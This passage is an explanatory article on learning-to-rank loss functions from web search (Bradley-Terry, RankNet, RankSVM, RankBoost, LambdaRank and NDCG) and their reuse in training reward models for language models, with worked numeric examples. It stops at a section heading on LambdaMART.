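# Learning-to-rank losses from web search and their reuse for training language models on ranked responses

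## What do ranking web pages and scoring chatbot responses have in common?

Learning to rank is a branch of machine learning that trains models to put items in a good order. It developed in web search, where an engine receives a query, gathers candidate documents and ranks them so that some appear at the top of the page. Between 2005 and 2010, search researchers created a family of loss functions for this task. A loss function is a formula that measures the mismatch between a model's output and the training data, and training adjusts the model to reduce it. The same formulas, or very similar ones, are now used to train chatbots, where the items to rank are alternative responses to one user's message.

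### From queries to prompts

A search data set contains queries, a group of documents for each query, and human judgments of how well those documents answer it. *Learning to Rank for Information Retrieval* (Liu, 2009), a tutorial whose vocabulary the field still uses, lists three forms of judgment. Raters may grade each document on its own, say from Bad to Perfect, choose the more relevant of two documents, or put the whole group in order. Microsoft (2010) released a large public data set of graded documents, with more than 30,000 queries and grades from 0 (irrelevant) to 4 (perfectly relevant), all from a retired labelling set of its search engine Bing. It also describes each page in relation to the query with 136 numbers, such as how many of the query's words appear in the title and how often users clicked on the page.

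The model takes in those 136 numbers and returns a single score. Sorting the documents by score gives the ranking. Liu observes that most methods use a function that scores one document at a time, even when they train it on pairs or whole lists. In principle, a model could instead take in several documents at once and return their order directly.

In language model training, a prompt takes the place of the query. Developers sample several responses to the prompt from the model, and people say which they prefer. Developers usually use these preferences for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, describes in three steps. First, developers fine-tune a pretrained language model on responses that people wrote. Next, they collect human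 comparisons between sampled responses and train a second model, the reward model, to give higher scores to the responses people preferred. Finally, the language model, now called the policy (a probability distribution over responses to a prompt), generates responses to further prompts. The reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy towards responses that score well, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started. Because the reward model does the scoring, training can use many more responses than people judge. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), between 5,000 and 60,000 human judgments supported a final stage of two million sampled responses. RLHF has since become one of several training stages. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) places it alongside fine-tuning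 on worked examples and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and describes it as mainly a way to train for style and other preferences that are hard to quantify.

*LiPO* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2024) defines the parallel with search directly, treating the prompt as the query and the responses as the documents. (The first author is Tianqi Liu; Tie-Yan Liu wrote the 2009 tutorial.) In both search and response ranking, a model must learn one score per item, and only the differences between items for the same query or prompt matter, because a page about mortgage rates never competes with a page about jaguars, and a poem never competes with a bug fix.

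Search raters often give grades, while the labellers who judge chatbot responses mostly compare them. Ziegler and colleagues asked for absolute numbers in early experiments, but people found it hard to make fine distinctions consistently, and tests on synthetic tasks indicated that comparisons were almost as useful. Because anyone can turn grades into comparisons, the difference between the two kinds of label matters less. A page with grade 3 ranks above a page with grade 1, and two pages with equal grades yield no comparison. Turning comparisons into grades is harder, because knowing that one document ranks above another does not determine the grade of either.

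### Four responses and three kinds of loss

To illustrate the losses, suppose a labeller ranks four responses to one prompt as A, B, C, D, from best to worst. The responses get the labels 3, 2, 1 and 0, and a partly trained model scores them as follows.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Model's score | 1 | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| True position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Position by score | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

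The model's only mistake is ranking B above A. The table would work just as well for four web pages with grades from 3 to 0.

Liu sorts the ways of penalizing a ranking mistake into pointwise, pairwise and listwise losses, according to how many items each loss takes as input at once.

A pointwise loss compares each score with that item's own label and ignores the other items. The simplest version adds up squared errors, which here gives (3 − 1)² + (2 − 2)² + (1 − 0)² + (0 + 1)² = 6. A model with scores of 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 puts all four responses in the right order, yet its squared error is 11.34, so this loss favors the model with the wrong ranking. Liu objects that a relevance grade is a qualitative judgment, so it makes little sense to train a model to match its exact value. *A Survey of Model Architectures in Information Retrieval* (2025) likewise faults the approach for ignoring that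 ranking concerns relative order. Still, if every score matches its label exactly, the order is also right, and the tutorial reports a theoretical result that a small enough squared error guarantees a small ranking error. The drawback is that much of the training effort goes into matching exact values that the ranking doesn't need.

A pairwise loss is a sum over pairs of items, and each term depends only on the difference between the two scores. The four responses form six pairs. The model orders five of them correctly and gets A against B wrong, while the model with the tiny scores gets all six right. RankNet, a neural network ranker from 2005, trains on a loss of this kind. Liu points to a weakness in this approach: a pair of documents alone gives almost no information about where each stands in the full list. If the model had swapped C and D instead, with the same gap in scores, the loss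 on that pair would have been just as large, even though a searcher cares far more about the top of the page than the bottom.

In a listwise loss, an item's contribution depends on the whole list it is ranked with. Adding a fifth response, E, can therefore change what A and B contribute, whereas in a pairwise loss it only adds new terms involving E and leaves the term for A and B unchanged. One way to build a listwise loss is with the Plackett-Luce model, which assigns a probability to an entire ranking. The distinction between pairwise and listwise losses is not always clear. Liu and colleagues classify one loss as listwise even though its formula is a sum over pairs, because it multiplies each pair by a weight that depends on the two items' current positions in the list.

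### The Bradley-Terry model

A pairwise loss needs a rule that turns the difference between two scores into a number. Because people disagree with each other, it makes more sense for that number to be the predicted probability that a labeller prefers one response to the other than for the rule to check only which score is larger. When Ziegler and colleagues themselves picked the best of four short texts, they agreed with each other about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

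Statisticians have had a formula for this since long before search engines. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace it to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo, who wrote of the "playing strengths" of competitors, and to Bradley and Terry, who formalised it in 1952. Every item $i$ has a positive strength $\gamma_i$, and its chance of winning a comparison is its share of the combined strength:

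$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_i + \gamma_j}$$

A strength has to be positive, which is awkward for a model whose output can be any number. So let the strength be the exponential of the score, $\gamma_i = e^{s_i}$. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{s_i}$ then gives

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i} + e^{s_j}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}} = \text{sigmoid}(s_i - s_j)$$

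The sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%.

In the running example, A has a score of 1 and B a score of 2. The difference is −1, so the model gives A a probability of 1 / (1 + e) ≈ 0.27 of beating B. The strengths, about 2.72 for A and 7.39 for B, give the same probability, since 2.72 / (2.72 + 7.39) ≈ 0.27. The labeller preferred A, so the model assigned a low probability to the actual outcome. Training on that comparison raises A's score relative to B's.

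The formula makes the strong assumption that a single number per item can account for every comparison. If A beats B more than half the time, and B beats C more than half the time, then under Bradley-Terry A's win rate against C must be at least as high as the larger of those two rates. No scores can fit preferences that run in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Fang and colleagues also point out that a full table of pairwise probabilities for *n* items has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 free entries, while the model has only *n* − 1 free numbers to reproduce them. For four responses, the model must reproduce six probabilities from three numbers.

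### Why the zero point is arbitrary

There are three free numbers and not four because one degree of freedom in the scores has no effect at all. Add the same constant *c* to every score for a prompt, and the difference between any two of them is

$$(s_i + c) - (s_j + c) = s_i - s_j$$

Adding the same constant to every score changes neither the ranking nor any Bradley-Terry probability, because the constant cancels when one score is subtracted from another. If the model had scored the four responses 101, 102, 100 and 99, A would still have a 27% chance against B. Doubling all the scores also keeps the ranking, but it widens the gap between A and B to two points and lowers A's chance to 12%. The squared-error loss from earlier does change when a constant is added. Adding 1 to each of the original scores would cut it from 6 to 2 without improving the ranking.

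Labellers compare responses only within a prompt, so the constant could even differ between prompts without contradicting any comparison. A response with a score of 2 to one prompt is therefore not necessarily better than a response with a score of 1 to another. A real reward model is one network shared by all prompts, so its scores for different prompts are related, but the comparisons do not determine how. *ResponseRank* (2025) concludes that even with a shared model, scores are meaningful only up to a shift, and only between items that similar training comparisons connect.

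Adding a constant to the reward of every response to a prompt does little harm to the reinforcement learning step in theory. It changes the average reward by the same amount under every policy, so the best policy stays the best. Developers still like to normalize the rewards before they start this step. Ouyang and colleagues shift the reward model's output so that responses written by their labellers have an average reward of 0. Ziegler and colleagues also fix the scale, setting the mean to 0 and the variance to 1 on samples from the original language model.

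### Why labellers rank several responses at once

When the training signal consists of pairs, many projects show people two responses and ask which is better. But the labeller first has to read and understand the prompt, which may be a long article to summarise. Ziegler and colleagues therefore showed four responses at a time and asked for the best, to spread the reading time over more responses. In the running example, a labeller would pick A, which settles three comparisons (A against B, C and D) and leaves the order of B, C and D open.

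A full ranking settles them all. Each of *K* responses meets *K* − 1 others, and counting that way includes every pair twice, so a ranking of *K* responses contains

$$\frac{K(K-1)}{2}$$

comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues asked for rankings of four to nine responses, explicitly to speed up the collection of comparisons. Four responses give 6 and nine give 36. To get the same 6 comparisons from separate two-way tasks, labellers would have to read a prompt six times and a response twelve times, against one prompt and four responses for the ranking. There is a saving on the machine side as well, since, as Liu and colleagues note, sampling many responses from a shared prompt is efficient.

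Ranking four responses gives six pairwise comparisons, but these carry a little less information than six separate judgments would. Once a labeller has put B above C and C above D, B must also rank above D, so that comparison adds no new judgment. Four responses can be ordered in only 24 ways, whereas six separate yes-or-no answers could come out in 64.

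## How does RankNet learn a ranking from pairs?

RankNet learns from comparisons like the six between A, B, C and D. Burges, Shaked and colleagues introduced it at Microsoft in *Learning to Rank using Gradient Descent* (2005) as a way to train a neural network on pairs of documents returned for the same query. Only the training uses pairs. Like most rankers, the network scores one document at a time, because judging documents two at a time would be too slow for many applications. Scoring 1,000 documents takes 1,000 evaluations, while comparing every pair takes 499,500.

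### From a score difference to a loss

RankNet minimizes a smooth loss rather than directly minimizing the number of pairs in the wrong order. Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the network's weights a little in whatever direction lowers the loss. The number of wrong pairs gives no such direction because it stays the same under small changes in the scores, then jumps when two scores cross.

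RankNet first applies the sigmoid to the score difference, which gives a predicted probability $P_{ij}$ that *i* belongs above *j*. Cross-entropy, a standard penalty for predicted probabilities, then compares this prediction with a target probability $\bar{P}_{ij}$ taken from the labels:

$$C_{ij} = -\bar{P}_{ij} \log P_{ij} - (1 - \bar{P}_{ij}) \log (1 - P_{ij})$$

Substituting the sigmoid (with natural logarithms) gives

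$$C_{ij} = (1 - \bar{P}_{ij})(s_i - s_j) + \log\left(1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}\right)$$

If the labels put *i* above *j*, the target is 1, so the first term disappears and leaves

$$C_{ij} = \log\left(1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}\right)$$

The table below lists the six pairs when A, B, C and D have scores of 1, 2, 0 and −1. The last column is the size of the gradient, explained below the table.

| Pair, better response first | Score difference | Predicted probability | Loss | Gradient size |
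|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | −1 | 0.269 | 1.313 | 0.731 |
| A, C | 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 | 0.269 |
| A, D | 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| B, C | 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| B, D | 3 | 0.953 | 0.049 | 0.047 |
| C, D | 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 | 0.269 |

The mean loss is 0.374. The one wrong pair accounts for 59% of the total loss. The five correct pairs account for the rest, because a correct pair's loss approaches zero only as the gap between its scores grows.

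The gradient tells the training procedure how the cost responds to each score:

$$\frac{\partial C_{ij}}{\partial s_i} = P_{ij} - \bar{P}_{ij} = -\frac{\partial C_{ij}}{\partial s_j}$$

When the target is 1, the gradient of the loss with respect to the score difference has size 1 − *P*, the probability that the model gave to the wrong order. Gradient descent pushes the better document's score up and the worse one's down by equal amounts.

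If the two scores are equal, the loss is log 2 ≈ 0.693 and the push is 0.5, so the scores still move apart. Burges (2010), in *From RankNet to LambdaRank to LambdaMART*, describes this as a margin built into the model. For a pair in the right order by five points, the loss and the push are both about 0.007, so the pair has almost no effect on training. For a pair in the wrong order by five points, the loss is 5.007 and the push is 0.993. Each further point of error adds about 1 to the loss, but the push never exceeds 1. Burges and colleagues expected this to make RankNet more robust to noisy labels than a quadratic loss, where the push keeps growing with the error and a single mislabeled pair can have a very large effect.

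### The same loss as Bradley-Terry

RankNet predicts probabilities with the Bradley-Terry formula, and its cost is the negative log-likelihood of that model. If the six comparisons are independent, the probability of seeing all six is the product of the probabilities in the table, about 0.106. The negative logarithm of 0.106 is 2.24, which is also the sum of the six losses. Minimizing RankNet's cost therefore means finding the scores that make the observed comparisons most probable.

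*Deep Neural Network for Learning to Rank Query-Text Pairs* (2018) presents RankNet as a Bradley-Terry model. The connection can be hard to see because papers on reward models write the loss in two forms, −log sigmoid(*s<sub>i</sub>* − *s<sub>j</sub>*) and log(1 + exp(*s<sub>j</sub>* − *s<sub>i</sub>*)), which Lambert shows are equal. Lambert also points out that maximizing the average probability differs from maximizing the average log-probability. The difference is largest for bad mistakes. On a pair that is wrong by five points, the gradient of the plain probability is only 0.007, so training would barely correct the mistake, whereas taking the logarithm raises the gradient to 0.993.

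The RankNet paper cites Bradley and Terry and notes that the exponential of a score could serve as an item's underlying probability of winning, as in their model, but it calls the assumption that such probabilities exist "overly restrictive for our needs". Its example is a ranking in which A is certain to beat B, B is certain to beat C, and A is certain to beat C. Under Bradley-Terry, A can be certain to beat B only if B's strength is zero, and an item with zero strength can't be certain to beat C.

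The example is correct, but it concerns the targets, not the network's predictions. The exponentials of any finite scores the network returns are valid Bradley-Terry strengths, and no predicted probability reaches 1. When the target is 1, training keeps moving the two scores apart by smaller and smaller amounts. RankNet can therefore train on targets that no Bradley-Terry model matches exactly, even though its own predictions always fit one.

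### Ties, chains and contradictions

The target can also be one half for two documents with the same grade, which makes the cost symmetric and lowest when the scores are equal. If A and B had the same grade in the running example, the push on each score would be 0.231, upward for A and downward for B, until the scores were equal. Burges and colleagues tried this on artificial data. In the largest run, tied pairs raised the number of training pairs from 101,858 to 122,500, but across all the runs they changed pairwise accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. The other experiments in the paper leave ties out.

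Targets between 0 and 1 can come from averaging several judges' preferences. If three out of four people prefer A to B, the target is 0.75, and the loss is lowest when A's score is log 3 ≈ 1.10 higher than B's. A larger gap would raise the loss, because the predicted probability that A is preferred would then exceed 0.75.

Targets along a chain constrain each other. Suppose A should beat B with probability 0.6 and B should beat C with probability 0.6. Those are odds of 1.5 to 1 each, and because score differences add up, the odds multiply. A's odds against C must be 2.25 to 1, a probability of 0.692. The general rule is

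$$\bar{P}_{ik} = \frac{\bar{P}_{ij}\bar{P}_{jk}}{1 + 2\bar{P}_{ij}\bar{P}_{jk} - \bar{P}_{ij} - \bar{P}_{jk}}$$

Confidence grows with distance in the ranking, so if C also beats D with probability 0.6, A beats D with probability 0.771. But if A beats B and B beats C with probability 0.5 each, A also beats C with probability 0.5. Burges and colleagues prove that the probabilities for neighboring items in any ordering determine the probabilities for all other pairs.

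Real judgments often break this rule, and then no set of scores reproduces every target. RankNet can still train on them. Burges gives the example of a judge who puts document 1 above 2, 2 above 3, and 3 above 1. Each document wins once and loses once, so when the scores are equal, the pushes on each document's score cancel and the total loss reaches its minimum of 3 log 2 ≈ 2.08. The model therefore treats the three documents as tied, which seems reasonable because the judgments favor none of them.

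### Other ways to penalize a pair

Training on pairs predates RankNet. In 1999, Herbrich, Graepel and Obermayer showed in *Support Vector Learning for Ordinal Regression* that predicting ordered grades reduces to classifying pairs. They then placed boundaries on the score axis to convert scores back into grades. RankNet omits the boundaries because a searcher sees only the order of the results.

Two other pairwise methods from those years, RankSVM and RankBoost, differ from RankNet in the shape of the loss. Thorsten Joachims introduced RankSVM in 2002 and trained it on clicks. If a user clicks on links 1, 3 and 7, Joachims, in *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data*, infers that link 3 should rank above link 2, and link 7 above links 2, 4, 5 and 6, because the user presumably read down the page and passed over them. Finding the linear scoring function that misorders the fewest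 pairs is an NP-hard problem, meaning that no efficient algorithm for it is known. RankSVM instead requires the better document to lead by at least one point and charges for any shortfall:

$$\max\left(0,\ 1 - (s_i - s_j)\right)$$

This is the hinge loss. RankSVM adds a penalty on large weights. Without it, a model that ordered every pair correctly could reach zero loss just by scaling up its scores.

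*An Efficient Boosting Algorithm for Combining Preferences* (Freund, Iyer and colleagues, 2003) describes RankBoost, which builds a ranker by adding together many weak ones. After each round, it gives more weight to the pairs that the latest weak ranker got wrong, so that they count more in training the next one. It uses the exponential loss exp(−(*s<sub>i</sub>* − *s<sub>j</sub>*)) on each pair. The table compares the three losses at different score leads for the better document.

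| Lead of the better document | RankNet | RankSVM (hinge) | RankBoost (exponential) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 5.007 | 6 | 148.4 |
| −1 | 1.313 | 2 | 2.718 |
| 0 | 0.693 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.313 | 0 | 0.368 |
| 3 | 0.049 | 0 | 0.050 |

For pairs in the right order by a comfortable margin, RankNet and RankBoost give almost the same small loss, while RankSVM's hinge loss is zero. In the running example, the hinge loss comes entirely from A against B, because every other pair has a lead of at least one point. For badly wrong pairs, RankNet's loss grows linearly, like RankSVM's. RankBoost's loss grows exponentially, which is a problem if the label is wrong. At a gap of five points, one mislabeled pair adds as much to RankBoost's loss as 148 tied pairs.

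### One backward pass per document

The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of documents, and the first version of RankNet processed each pair separately. It ran both documents forward through the network to score them, then ran backward through the network to find how each weight should change. In the running example, each of the four responses appears in three pairs, so RankNet needs twelve forward passes and twelve backward passes.

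Most of that work is repetition. For a single weight *w* in the network, the gradient from one pair is

$$\frac{\partial C_{ij}}{\partial w} = \lambda_{ij}\left(\frac{\partial s_i}{\partial w} - \frac{\partial s_j}{\partial w}\right), \qquad \lambda_{ij} = \frac{\partial C_{ij}}{\partial s_i}$$

The costly parts are the derivatives of the scores with respect to the weights, and each of them depends on only one document. The number $\lambda_{ij}$ is cheap, because it needs only the two scores. So the program can score every document once, add up all the $\lambda$ terms that involve a given document, and do a single backward pass for that document with the total:

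$$\sum_{\text{pairs}} \frac{\partial C_{ij}}{\partial w} = \sum_i \lambda_i \frac{\partial s_i}{\partial w}, \qquad \lambda_i = \sum_{j \text{ below } i} \lambda_{ij} - \sum_{j \text{ above } i} \lambda_{ji}$$

"Above" and "below" here refer to the order in the labels. For A, which belongs above the other three, the total is −(0.731 + 0.269 + 0.119) = −1.119. The totals for B, C and D are 0.564, 0.119 and 0.436. Training moves each score against its gradient, so A's score goes up and the others go down. If each score moved by exactly these amounts, the new scores would be 2.12, 1.44, −0.12 and −1.44, which would put the four in the right order and reduce the mean loss from 0.374 to 0.170. In a real network the scores share weights, so they can't all move independently.

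Burges, Ragno and Le published this shortcut in 2006 in *Learning to Rank with Nonsmooth Cost Functions* and measured the speedup. On 1,000 web queries, training ran 5.1 times faster for a one-layer network and 8.0 times faster for a two-layer network. They also timed both versions on artificial data with between 4,000 and 512,000 documents. Doubling the number of documents multiplied training time by about 3.8 without the shortcut, close to the factor of 4 expected from quadratic growth, and by about 2.3 with it. The program still does a little arithmetic for every pair, but this takes far less computation than running the network. The speedup came from grouping the terms by document; updating the weights once per query instead of once per pair did not help by itself. InstructGPT's reward model similarly saves computation by running each response through the network only once.

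### The 2005 experiment

The original RankNet paper used 17,004 English-language queries from the US market of a commercial search engine, with up to 1,000 documents per query. For each document, the network took 569 features drawn from the page's title, body and URL, the text of links pointing to it, and some properties that don't depend on the query. Raters had graded some of the documents from 1 to 5. Burges and colleagues trained on two thirds of the queries and split the rest equally between validation and testing.

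The raters had graded only documents that ranked highly, so even pages graded as poor matches were sometimes fairly relevant. To get clearer examples of bad results, the researchers added a random 2% of the ungraded documents to the training set. This gave 384,314 documents and 3,464,289 pairs.

The researchers compared RankNet with two older approaches, PRank and RankProp. PRank learns a score together with thresholds that divide the scores into grades. They tested a linear version, a version with quadratic combinations of features, and one that averages many PRank models. RankProp alternates between training a network to match numerical targets and adjusting those targets to reflect the network's current ranking. They measured ranking quality with NDCG over the first 15 results, which gives the top positions the most weight and equals 1 for a perfect ranking.

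| Method | NDCG on test queries, with 95% interval | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| PRank, quadratic | 0.327 ± 0.011 | 39 h 52 min |
| PRank, linear | 0.412 ± 0.010 | 11 min |
| PRank, averaged | 0.454 ± 0.011 | 10 h 23 min |
| RankProp, one layer | 0.460 ± 0.011 | 23 min |
| RankNet, one layer | 0.477 ± 0.010 | 1 h 7 min |
| RankNet, two layers | 0.488 ± 0.010 | 5 h 51 min |

Both RankNet models scored higher than all the other models. Comparing the one-layer RankNet with RankProp is the cleanest test of the pairwise cost, because both models are linear. RankNet's lead is only 0.017, and the intervals overlap. Overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference, particularly when both models rank the same queries, but the paper reports no paired test for these two. The second layer added 0.011, which was not statistically significant at the 5% level. It might have helped more with more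 data, since the two-layer model scored 0.500 on its training queries, while the one-layer model did about equally well on training and test queries.

All the baselines learn from one document at a time, so the experiment is evidence that training on pairs works better than those particular pointwise methods. It can't show whether RankNet's logistic loss is better than RankSVM's hinge loss or RankBoost's exponential loss, because neither method was a baseline.

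The absolute NDCG scores are harder to interpret. Raters had graded only about 1% of the documents in the test set. A relevant page without a grade adds nothing to the score and takes a position that a graded page could have filled, so even a perfect ranker would probably have scored below 1. Linden (2005), in *MSN Search and Learning to Rank*, read the scores as an accuracy below 50% and thought that looked mediocre, but NDCG does not measure the percentage of correct results.

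### What Microsoft gained

Microsoft put the new ranker into its search engine, then called MSN Search, in June 2005. Linden quotes the announcement by Ken Moss, the search engine's general manager, that the ranker had improved relevance and would let the team make progress faster. Microsoft's example was the query "pbs evolution videos", for which the correct page had risen to first place since early May. When Search Engine Watch tried the same query elsewhere for its report on the launch, Google and Ask Jeeves, neither of which claimed to use a neural network, also put that page first, and Yahoo put it second. MSN Search had therefore only caught up on this query, though one query is little evidence of overall quality.

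Burges compares RankNet with its predecessor in Microsoft's *RankNet*, a retrospective written after the paper won a 2015 Test of Time award from the machine learning conference that had published it. The previous training system, The Flying Dutchman, took several days on a computer cluster to produce a model, while RankNet took a couple of hours on one machine. A Microsoft article about the award gives RankNet's time as one day on one PC.

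RankNet also ranked results better than the old system. Burges attributes this to the neural network, which can represent many more relationships between features and relevance than the linear model it replaced. The deployment is therefore weak evidence for the pairwise loss itself, since Microsoft changed the type of model at the same time. Burges considers the importance of training speed the main technical lesson of the decade that followed, because faster training allows more experiments and larger data sets. He thinks these matter more than the choice of algorithm, provided the model is expressive enough.

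Microsoft later moved to other rankers, but researchers still use RankNet's loss. *DecisionRank* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses it to train language models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters to reorder 100 search results at once. These models learn from a larger language model's rankings, and the 2005 loss for each pair is multiplied by a weight that is largest for pairs involving the top positions. A second loss compares the smaller and larger models' choices as they work down the list. Combining the two losses worked better than using the RankNet loss alone on all four of the paper's benchmarks.

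## Why does LambdaRank weight some pairs more than others?

RankNet penalizes a mistake at the bottom of the list as much as an equally large mistake at the top. In 2006, Burges and colleagues introduced LambdaRank, which keeps RankNet's pairs but multiplies each pair's gradient by how much ranking quality would change if the two items swapped places.

### DCG and NDCG

The usual measure of ranking quality here is NDCG, which the 2005 experiment also used. It builds on discounted cumulative gain (DCG), which adds up a contribution from each position in the ranking:

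$$\text{DCG} = \sum_{i=1}^{T} \frac{2^{l_i} - 1}{\log_2(1 + i)}$$

Here $l_i$ is the label of the item in position *i*, and *T* is the number of positions that count, such as 10 for the first page of results. The numerator is the item's gain. Labels of 3, 2, 1 and 0 give gains of 7, 3, 1 and 0, so one item with the top label has a larger gain than two items with the next label combined. The denominator is the discount. An item in first place keeps its full gain, while items in second, third and fourth place keep 63%, 50% and 43% of theirs.

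The model in the running example ranks the responses B, A, C, D, which gives a DCG of 3 + 4.42 + 0.5 + 0 = 7.92. The true order gives the highest possible DCG, 9.39. NDCG is the model's DCG divided by this maximum, or 0.843. The division puts queries on a common scale, because a query with many relevant documents can reach a much higher DCG than a query with few.

If the model had put A and B in the right order and swapped C and D instead, NDCG would have been 0.993. The mistake at the top lowers NDCG 21 times as much as the mistake at the bottom.

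### Why training can't follow NDCG directly

NDCG, like the number of wrong pairs, depends on the scores only through the order they produce, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and gradient descent can't optimize it directly. In the running example, raising A's score from 1 to 1.9 leaves NDCG at 0.843, because B's score is still higher, at 2. When A's score passes 2, NDCG jumps to 1.

One workaround is to train with RankNet's loss and keep the version of the network with the best NDCG on held-out queries. Burges reports that this works quite well. But RankNet's loss is a smooth stand-in for the number of pairs in the wrong order, and that number can fall while the top of the list gets worse. In Burges's illustration, one relevant page is ranked first and another is below 13 irrelevant pages, which makes 13 pair errors. Moving the top page down three places adds three errors, and moving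 the other page up five places removes five, so the total falls to 11. The searcher now has to get past three irrelevant pages to reach a relevant one. If each relevant page has a label of 1, NDCG falls from 0.77 to 0.44.

Burges and colleagues also had a practical reason to favor the top of the ranking, since a model has limited capacity. If one relevant document is ranked second and another is near the bottom, moving the second-ranked one to the top takes a much smaller change in score, so it is a better use of that capacity.

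### The LambdaRank rule

For each query, LambdaRank scores all the items and sorts them. For every pair with different labels, it then works out how much NDCG would change if the two items swapped places and everything else stayed where it was. This change is the pair's lambda weight. If *i* has the higher label, the gradient is RankNet's gradient times the weight:

$$\lambda_{ij} = \frac{-1}{1 + e^{s_i - s_j}} \, |\Delta \text{NDCG}_{ij}|$$

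LambdaRank then adds up the terms for each item and runs one backward pass per item, as the fast version of RankNet does. After the update, it sorts the items again and computes new weights.

The table applies the rule to the running example, using changes in DCG. Dividing them all by 9.39 would give the changes in NDCG and leave the ratios the same.

| Pair | Change in DCG from a swap | RankNet push | LambdaRank push |
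|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 1.476 | 0.731 | 1.079 |
| A, C | 0.786 | 0.269 | 0.211 |
| A, D | 1.402 | 0.119 | 0.167 |
| B, C | 1.000 | 0.119 | 0.119 |
| B, D | 1.708 | 0.047 | 0.081 |
| C, D | 0.069 | 0.269 | 0.019 |

The push on A and B is 2.7 times the push on C and D under RankNet, and about 58 times under LambdaRank. The ratio grows because A and B differ in gain by 4 while C and D differ by 1, and because moving between first and second place changes the discount more than moving between third and fourth. B and D, at opposite ends of the list, have the largest weight, but the model already separates them by three points, so their push stays small.

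In total, the pushes raise A's score by 1.458 and lower B's by 0.879, C's by 0.312 and D's by 0.267. LambdaRank pushes C down slightly harder than D, whereas RankNet would have pushed D down much harder than C. LambdaRank's update therefore narrows the gap between C and D, even though C belongs above D.

Burges and colleagues chose this rule by experiment rather than deriving it from NDCG. They wrote ten candidate rules, including some that treated the documents as if springs connected them, and kept the one that worked best on validation data from web search. The rule also works for other measures of ranking quality if the change in that measure replaces the change in NDCG. Donmez, Svore and Burges adapted it to four of them in *On the Local Optimality of LambdaRank*.

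### The 2006 experiments

The comparison with RankNet used three data sets. On artificial data with 10,000 training queries, LambdaRank was clearly better. LambdaRank also did better on web search data, which had 10,000 training queries and 367 features per document. There, a one-layer LambdaRank network roughly matched a two-layer RankNet network when NDCG was measured over more of the top ten positions. On a company's internal search data, with only 400 queries in all, LambdaRank had higher average scores, but the difference was not statistically significant.

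The RankNet baseline was fair because the researchers chose its final network by validation NDCG. The web result may slightly overstate LambdaRank's performance, because they picked its rule from the ten candidates using validation queries from the same data set, although they tested it on separate queries.

### Is there a loss behind the gradients?

LambdaRank specifies gradients without specifying a loss. Gradient descent can still run, but there may be no quantity that training steadily reduces, because a set of slopes doesn't always belong to a function. Burges gives the example of a function of *x* and *y* whose slope is 1 in the *x* direction and *x* in the *y* direction. Between (0, 0) and (1, 1), the function would rise by 1 + 1 = 2 if we moved along *x* first, but by 0 + 1 = 1 if we moved along *y* first. A function can't have two values at the same point, so no function has these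 slopes.

For the pushes in LambdaRank to be the gradient of some loss, every pair of items must satisfy

$$\frac{\partial \lambda_j}{\partial s_k} = \frac{\partial \lambda_k}{\partial s_j}$$

In words, changing *k*'s score must affect the push on *j* exactly as much as changing *j*'s score affects the push on *k*. LambdaRank meets this condition as long as the order of the items stays the same. The weights are then constants, and the loss is RankNet's loss with each pair's term multiplied by its weight.

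The weights change abruptly when two items swap ranks. Suppose A has a score of 2, D has a score of −1, and B and C are almost tied at 0, with C just ahead. With DCG weights, the loss is 1.04. If B moves just ahead of C, which is the correct order, the loss jumps to 1.15, mainly because A and C are now further apart in the ranking, as are B and D, so those pairs get larger weights. Adding a different constant to the loss for each ordering can't remove the jump, because the size of the jump depends on the scores of A and D. So no single continuous loss has a gradient that matches LambdaRank's everywhere.

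### Testing whether training reaches a peak of NDCG

Even without such a loss, training might still end at a point where NDCG can't easily improve. *On Using Simultaneous Perturbation Stochastic Approximation for IR Measures* (Yue and Burges, 2007) tested this by changing one network weight at a time in trained LambdaRank networks and plotting the average NDCG on the training queries. The plot for a single query has steps, but it looks increasingly smooth when averaged over 100, 1,000 and then 10,000 queries. The trained values were very close to the peaks of the averaged curves.

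Another experiment trained the network on NDCG directly, by shifting all its weights slightly at random and measuring how NDCG changed. The best version reached an NDCG of 0.677 on web test queries, against 0.707 for LambdaRank. NDCG changes in small steps as the weights change, and even with 10,000 training queries those steps were still large enough to push the weights in the wrong direction.

Changing one weight at a time can miss an improvement that needs several weights to change together. Burges therefore describes a second test, which moves all the weights a little in a random direction and checks whether NDCG falls. If a fraction *p* of all directions led to a higher NDCG, the chance that *n* random directions would miss all of them is

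$$(1 - p)^n$$

If 1% of directions increased NDCG, the chance that 459 randomly chosen directions would include none of them is just under 1%. So if NDCG falls in all 459, we can be 99% confident that fewer than 1% of directions increase it.

The test could still miss a rare direction that raises NDCG. Suppose a network has 367 weights, and NDCG curves upward along one of them and equally sharply downward along the other 366. A random direction would lead uphill only if more than half of its squared length lay along that one weight. The average share is 1/367, so almost certainly none of 459 random directions would lead uphill. The test also can't show that no better peak exists elsewhere, or that the model will do well on new queries. Yue and Burges left open what a resting point of LambdaRank implies in theory about NDCG.

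### LambdaMART and the Yahoo challenge

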